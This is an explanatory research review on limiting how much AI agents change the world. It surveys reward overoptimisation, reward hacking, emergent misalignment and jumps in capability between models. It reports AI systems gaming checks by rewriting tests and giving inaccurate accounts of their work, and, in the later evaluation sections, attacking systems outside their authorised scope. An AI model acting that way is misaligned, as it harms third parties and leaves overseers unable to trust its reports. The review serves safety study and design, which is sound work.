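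In most cases, the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated, even in the agents that exploited the proxy, so designers who checked only this correlation could easily have missed the exploitation. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector did at best slightly better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

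### Smooth curves in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found much more gradual changes. They studied reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting human preferences is expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its outputs. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and used the large one to measure the true reward.

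One of their methods was best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers, and the small reward model picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original language model. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2:

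| KL divergence (nats) | Answers sampled, n | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |

Designers who raised this budget in steps would see the reward level off well before it fell. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, R = d(α − β log d). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that this second curve also fits training methods without a separate reward model.

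Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This is some evidence that a fixed budget could suit a stronger agent, although two models are a small sample. The optimisation method made more difference than model size. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve similar gains, so a budget chosen for one would be wrong for the other. Gao and colleagues also warn that a small, well-targeted change could greatly alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

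The best budget also depends on how accurate the objective is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a far larger model standing in for people, and trained the small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under their theory, which assumes rewards follow a bell curve, the recommended KL budget grows with the logarithm itself. Ten times as much data would then raise the budget by only about 2.3 nats, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 6.

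Some curves have a different shape. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports best-of-n experiments in which the true reward fell from the start, and others in which it stayed flat or fell for a while, then suddenly rose.

### Why one experiment jumps and the other doesn't

Gao and colleagues averaged the true reward over answers to many prompts, which can hide sudden changes in individual answers. Suppose the chosen answer to each of 1,000 prompts switches abruptly from good to bad, lowering its reward by 1 unit, and the switches are spread evenly over KL budgets from 2 to 12 nats. The average reward then falls steadily over that range, by 0.1 units per nat.

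Pan and colleagues also averaged over repeated simulations, but all the simulations at a given network size used the same policy. Once an agent has learned that stopping on the slip road increases average speed, it can do so in nearly every simulation, and averaging then doesn't smooth out the change.

Gao and colleagues followed a language model as it moved gradually away from its starting behaviour, whereas Pan and colleagues trained a new agent for each network size. Nothing kept each new agent's behaviour close to that of a smaller one.

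A smooth average also doesn't show how the harm is spread. A 1% fall in average reward could mean that every answer is 1% worse, or that one in 100 is worthless.

### When the agent runs out of room

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation for why the true reward first rises and then falls. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the possible points form a shape with flat sides. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. When the policy reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

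Suppose a factory agent has a nine-hour shift. It spends x hours making paperclips and y hours adding false entries to the production log. Its proxy reward is 4x + 5y, and the true reward is 2x − y.

| Stage | Hours making clips | Hours falsifying the log | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The shift is full | 4 | 5 | 41 | 3 |
| End of training | 0 | 9 | 45 | −9 |

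At first, the agent has spare time, so it can do more useful work and also make more false entries. Once the shift is full, it can raise the proxy reward only by replacing useful work with false entries. Gaining the last 4 points of proxy reward lowers the true reward by 12 points.

The true reward changes direction here without jumping, but a small change in the proxy can make it jump. If an hour of falsifying the log earned 3.9 points instead of 5, a fully trained agent would spend the whole shift making clips, for a true reward of 18. At 4.1 points, it would spend the whole shift on the log, for a true reward of −9. Karwowski and colleagues found this in an environment with two states and two actions, where the policy jumped to a different corner once the proxy differed enough from the true reward.

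They then tested how common this rise and fall is, using four kinds of small environment and many randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. They varied how strongly the agent favoured high-scoring actions over random ones. The true reward eventually dropped as the agent optimised harder in 19.3% of the experiments.

Their explanation also suggests when to stop training. Designers estimate θ, the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward when both are drawn as arrows. They track how much proxy reward the agent gains for each unit of distance its policy moves, and stop training when this falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the factory, the agent gains 6.4 points per unit of distance until the shift is full, and 0.7 afterwards. If the designers set θ to the true angle, about 78°, the threshold is 6.3 and training stops at a true reward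 of 3. If they set θ to 5°, the threshold is 0.6 and training continues until the true reward has fallen to −9.

The stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but it can stop optimisation too early. It stops as soon as any plausible true reward might start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The guarantee does not hold if the designers' estimate of θ is too low.

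This rule is similar to the penalty form of an impact budget, which also weighs each further gain against a penalty. The rule uses distance between policies instead of impact, and the designers' confidence in the proxy determines R. The budget should be smaller when they trust the proxy less.

### Limiting changes in the states an agent visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also penalise distance from a trusted policy, but they measure it by the states the agent visits as well as the actions it takes. States matter because a small change in actions can have large consequences. For example, a driver who turns the wheel the wrong way once on a mountain road can end up in a ravine, even if all their other actions match a good driver's.

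They measure the change with the χ² divergence, which for the states alone is

χ² = Σ μ(s)²/μ₀(s) − 1,

where μ(s) is how often the agent visits state s and μ₀(s) is how often the trusted policy does. This reacts much more strongly to rare states than the KL divergence does. The change from one in a million to one half, which needs only 6.2 nats of KL divergence, has a χ² divergence of about 250,000.

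Laidlaw and colleagues tested this penalty in several environments, including some from Pan and colleagues, and it led to better true reward in every one. When they penalised only changes in actions, they found it difficult in some environments to prevent exploitation while still letting the agent improve on the trusted policy.

Their theory also suggests how heavy the penalty should be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates this strength as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward under the trusted policy. A correlation of 0.6 gives a strength of 0.8σ, while 0.95 gives about 0.31σ.

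These experiments come closest to testing an impact budget, though they compare the agent with a trusted policy instead of with doing nothing. That comparison would help in the slip road example, because a trusted driver merges, so staying parked would count as a large change. But like a quantiliser, this method depends on a trusted policy and also restricts good plans that are unusual.

### Language models that learn to cheat

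Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. Language models often learn to do this during reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that required combining some numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the puzzle file and the file that tested the solution, so instead of solving the puzzle, they could change the target or rewrite the test so that it always passed.

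Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that hadn't learned to cheat and trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, of which fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) involved cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of these models went from almost never cheating to cheating 80–90% of the time, and their true performance got worse as they cheated more. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size with the same preparation, hardly cheated at all.

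The proxy reward was the same for every model, so the models' earlier training made the difference. Designers who had tested only Llama-3.1-8B would have thought the reward was safe. The cheating began within about 100 training steps, but the published curves use a rolling average, so they can't show whether it increased gradually or jumped from one step to the next.

Measurements other than the rate of cheating might give an earlier warning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) followed models during training on coding tasks with three loopholes in the tests. Before the models began to cheat consistently, they first got better at judging whether their own code was correct, then at predicting whether it would pass the tests, and then at reasoning about loopholes.

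When the researchers closed some of the loopholes, the models used the others, much as Arbital's happiness-maximising AI switches to another drug each time one is banned. When the researchers rewarded only correct solutions, the models stopped cheating openly but kept much of their ability to find and use loopholes. They quickly started cheating again when the researchers brought back the flawed reward.

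Some changes inside the models look abrupt. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found that training adjusted the models' parameters in a steady direction in normal runs, but the adjustments turned sharply away from that direction in runs that led to reward hacking.

Models may also exploit a reward without training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments with hidden safety goals. Capable models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on the hidden goals, and reinforcement learning on the visible reward didn't fix this.

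### Sharp transitions during fine-tuning

In other experiments, researchers trained models on flawed examples instead of flawed rewards. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code, and found that it also expressed a wish to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later that year, Edward Turner and colleagues reported that it can begin abruptly during training, along with a sharp change inside the model.

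In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the original result in GPT-4o. They then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two models became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. The two consistent models each had more than 200 billion parameters.

One of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1, changed sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein compared it with a copy trained on secure code. In one run, the two were almost equally well aligned until step 8 of 40, although the model had already learned 93% of the coding task by then. The gap then widened quickly, reaching about 3 points on a 10-point scale by the end of training. Designers who watched only the model's progress on the task would have seen little change while its answers to unrelated questions became dangerous.

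Stopping early would have avoided the misalignment in all seven affected runs, and in five of them the model would have kept at least 90% of what it had learned. But for another large model, Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. Designers therefore can't reuse a safe stopping point from one run in the next, even with the same model and data.

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found a much earlier change in a small model with 7 billion parameters, which they checked every two steps. When they trained it on bad medical answers, malicious replies appeared after only 3–4% of the training. By step 20, the malice score had reached 31 or 47 out of 100, depending on how bad the answers were. Training on incorrect maths produced almost no malice. In both cases the model began to make things up, and with the medical data it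 did so before it became malicious. Park and colleagues suggest using this fabrication as a warning sign. They put its lead over malice at 18–22 checkpoints, but that can't be the time between the first signs of each, because malice had appeared by the eighth checkpoint.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the internal transition that Edward Turner and colleagues had reported. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, and the direction of its internal changes turned sharply at around step 200, but the turn didn't coincide with the change in its answers. In later phases, the direction kept swinging back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse.

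Differences in answer length explained another apparent jump. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the model's misalignment almost at once, and further examples of risky advice didn't bring it back. Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

The way researchers score answers can also make a gradual change look sudden. Rao and colleagues counted a coherent answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and its average falls steadily:

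| Average alignment score | Share of answers below 30 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2% |
| 35 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 25 | 84% |
| 20 | 98% |

The average score only halves, but the share of misaligned answers goes from almost none to almost all. Researchers can check whether a jump comes from the cutoff by reporting the scores as well as the share below it. A change of scale wouldn't remove the jump on the slip road, because the agent's car either merges or stays parked.

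## Whether abilities and conduct jump from one model to the next

Designers who set an impact budget for one model may keep it for the next, so they need to know whether a new model usually behaves slightly or completely differently from the old one. Researchers have debated a version of this question since 2022, mostly about what models can do and more recently about how they behave.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

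*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger language models have it and smaller ones don't. When tested on such an ability, models do little better than random guessing until they reach a certain scale, measured by training compute, number of parameters or amount of data, and then do much better. Researchers couldn't have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Wei and colleagues as saying that many other abilities improve smoothly, some get worse with scale, and some never rise above chance.

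In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring might be creating the jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that an all-or-nothing score can rise sharply while the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text rises smoothly and predictably.

For example, suppose a test asks for ten-digit answers and gives a mark only when all ten digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a mark is p¹⁰:

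| Model | Digits right | Answers completely right | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% | Almost 0% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% | Almost 0% |

Digit accuracy rises by 10 percentage points with each model. But on a test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably score zero, while the fifth would get about 35 right. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that the effect is stronger when researchers test only a few models. To someone who tested only models 1 and 5, the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

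If designers gave partial marks, they could see the improvement coming. The all-or-nothing score would still matter if a harmful plan works only when every step succeeds, as in the earlier 20-step example.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Later studies found that scoring doesn't explain every jump. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models on two multiple-choice exams and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They scored each exam by accuracy, by the probability the model gave to the correct option, and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. All three scores improved markedly once the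 loss fell below a certain threshold, although the probability and the Brier score are continuous.

An average can also hide changes that later look like a jump. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated easy questions from hard ones. As models grew, they first got worse at the hard questions before they got better. On the easy questions, they improved, got worse for a while, and then improved steadily. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of each:

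| Model size | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Medium | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Large | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| Very large | 70% | 40% | 55% |

The average stays flat until the last step, but the separate results show that the models were changing all along. Wu and Lo used this pattern to predict when the average would start to rise sharply.

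Luck can also decide whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. The models' results clustered into distinct groups instead of spreading evenly around an average. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with the model's largest error on any one piece of the answer, a measure that changes smoothly if the individual errors do.

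Suppose a small model has a 40% chance of landing in the successful group and a larger one has a 60% chance. Averaged over many training runs, performance improves modestly with size. But if a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 36% chance that the small one fails and the large one succeeds, which would look like a jump, and a 16% chance of the reverse. Developers rarely train a leading model many times, so they can't easily tell luck from the effect of scale.

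*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that chance also affects when an ability appears during training. Some abilities appeared early when the researchers altered a small number of attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier text to use. A model that fails a test may therefore need only a small change to pass it.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes emergent abilities as appearing abruptly instead of improving gradually, while *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still calls their suddenness contested. The evidence supports the view that some jumps are real and others result from how abilities are scored. Much of the evidence for real jumps comes from small models or single tasks, so it doesn't show how often such jumps happen in the most capable models.

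### Steady progress on an index and a leap on one test

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests in its Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), the score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

By contrast, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best score on its ARC-AGI-3 test, which measures how well AI systems handle unfamiliar environments, was 0.50% in March 2026, 30.16% in July and 62.7% in September. The foundation's Greg Kamradt called GPT-6 Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance" in a comment OpenAI published.

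Both can be true because a single test is sensitive only to a certain range of ability. Models below that range score close to zero, and models above it score close to 100%. Within it, a modest gain in ability can raise the score a lot. An index that combines easier and harder tests changes less, because most of the tests have their steepest rises at different levels of ability.

One way to allow for this is to convert each score into odds, by dividing it by the part of the test the model still fails:

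| Month in 2026 | Best score on ARC-AGI-3 | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.50% | 0.005 |
| July | 30.16% | 0.43 |
| September | 62.7% | 1.68 |

The odds grew about 86-fold in the roughly four months to July and about fourfold in the next six weeks, which is roughly a tripling each month in both periods. That is very fast, but it doesn't necessarily involve a sudden change of pace. Three scores from models by two companies are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

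A smooth index can also be made up of many small jumps, like the average over 1,000 prompts in an earlier example. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes a hypothesis that language models learn each skill abruptly, but learn so many that overall performance improves smoothly. If so, designers could predict the index well and still not know when the model would learn a particular dangerous skill.

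A model's score can also depend on its harness, the software that connects it to a test. The ARC Prize Foundation gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that had features designed by OpenAI for managing what the model keeps in view. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* also warns that features such as lasting memory can affect ARC-AGI-3 results. Designers who tested a budget with the plain version of a model would have good reason to test the budget again before adding memory or tools.

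### A network that one model never broke into

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found an even sharper contrast between models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

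OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. Other security tests also found a large improvement between them, but a less extreme one:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt at each task | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SRE-Bench, up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |

The figures for SRE-Bench and ExploitBench are OpenAI's own. The security company Irregular found a more gradual change in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The newer model did better on easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level of difficulty.

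Only a complete solution counts on Zero Energy, so the older model may have come close or got nowhere. The score also can't show progress beyond 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't improve on GPT-6 Astra's perfect record, but it was much faster. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, with the median cost falling from $429 to $168.

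AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start further inside it than AISI intended. The test is therefore a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed against real companies. It still matters to designers, who could have set a budget on the mistaken assumption that models would be unable to do what they did in this test until at least 2027.

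GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, was a smaller step on general tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports that it scored 62 on a separate index by the company Artificial Analysis, about 5 points above its predecessor and 3 below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

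### Attacks outside the authorised scope

A more capable model doesn't necessarily behave worse, so AISI also tests conduct. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult security challenges and told them which computer networks they were allowed to attack. The internet also seemed to be available. Runs usually began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times and turned off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model did, so no real system was at risk.

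Without being asked to, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, but the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios.

In the ten scenarios where it had attacked most often in early testing, GPT-6 Astra also asked the operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs, which the older models never did. The test software always sent an automatic reply telling the model to use its best judgement, and the model treated this as permission in 44% of runs. Designers would want a model to ask, so the change in conduct was not simply for the worse.

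AISI later published results for eight models on the same evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reported how often each one tried to complete an attack:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
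| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The attack rate rose with each OpenAI model. Among Anthropic's models, it jumped from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero in later models. Someone who had seen only the first two results might have expected the next model to attack nearly every time.

Part of the rise may reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness. When Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. Suppose a model is willing to attack in 60% of runs but can get past the obstacles in only 10% of those, so it attacks in 6% of all runs. If its successor is equally willing but gets past the obstacles half the time, it attacks in 30%. The developer would see a fivefold rise in attacks, although only the model's skill had changed. This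 can't be the whole explanation for the OpenAI models, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly gave scope or harm as their reason for stopping.

GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol because it thought nobody would be hurt. It concluded in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. Souly and colleagues still consider its conduct worrying, since it broke the rules of the task either way and sometimes attacked targets it had called real.

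The later Anthropic models more often suspected that researchers were testing their alignment, which may have made them behave better, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say with confidence that these models are better aligned. Mythos 5, however, raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Low attack rates are also statistically uncertain, since a model that makes no attacks in 300 independent runs could still have a true attack rate of about 1%.

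### A test that points the other way

OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

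The newer model's conduct was either much better or much worse, depending on the test. Both organisations based their scenarios on recent incidents, but a model can learn to avoid one kind of violation and still commit another. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra usually thought its results were fabricated, which makes that test harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested also limits what OpenAI's results can establish. Together, the tests are good evidence that conduct can change a lot between models, but poor evidence of whether it is getting better or worse overall.

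In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking them first.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved in other ways, as it was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits against letting it push through obstacles. Designers who choose an impact budget face a similar trade-off. These reports include no figures from OpenAI, so we can't tell from them whether a small increase in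 persistence caused a large change in conduct.

The decline may not have come from greater underlying ability. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate the cause, and use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that this model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Conduct therefore seems to have worsened and then partly recovered while general ability increased.

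### Why two models don't make a curve

The difference between the attack rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show what a model halfway between the two would do. Any two results can fit a straight line, a gentle curve or a sudden step.

Even three models may not be enough to identify a jump without a good measure of their strength. The attack rates for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were 0%, 7% and 32%. If the models were equally far apart in strength, the second increase would be more than three times as steep as the first. But if the first gap in strength were one unit and the second were four, the rate would have risen by 7 points per unit and then by about 6, which is nearly a straight line.

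Developers also change much more than strength between models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it made changes intended to improve alignment at every stage from the initial training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, so comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol can't isolate the effect of greater strength. Pan and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect in their traffic experiments by training networks of many sizes on the same flawed reward. Researchers could do something similar with one language model by varying how long it may think about each task while keeping its training and instructions the same.

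### Why an authorised scope isn't an impact budget

An authorised scope limits what an agent may do or which systems it may touch, not how much it may change overall. Suppose the factory agent may adjust only its own machines. It could stay within this scope and still make the workers ill by running the machines without dust filters. It could also go outside the scope with almost no impact, for example by looking up tomorrow's weather.

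A scope can leave gaps as well. OpenAI describes earlier AISI tests in which the instructions listed the networks an agent could attack and several systems it couldn't. The agents also had internet access to download tools, but nobody had told them exactly how they could use it. An impact budget would apply to actions on the internet without anyone listing them, provided the measure registered their effects.

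The scope in AISI's tests was also an instruction that the model could misread or ignore, whereas an impact budget is part of the agent's rule for choosing plans. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra attacked most often, Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The wording made a large difference, but the tests had no R, so they give little evidence about what would happen if designers changed it.

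Attack rates don't measure impact either. Each run with an attack counts once, whether the attack would have affected one small project or thousands of companies. So the rise from 6% to 29% doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra had about five times the impact of GPT-5.6 Sol, or that it would need a fifth of the budget.

Järviniemi and colleagues provide evidence of a weakness that a real impact budget could share. They investigated an incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real person's software project while claiming that the person was simulated. In a simulation of the incident, they edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

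An agent that estimated its own impact in this way could treat a harmful attack as having no impact, so even a tiny budget wouldn't stop it. But Mythos 5 usually gave a better answer when the researchers asked it about the attack separately. After about four edits, it was more likely than not to say that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Designers might therefore get more accurate estimates by having a separate copy of the model that isn't trying to complete the task assess each plan before the agent acts.
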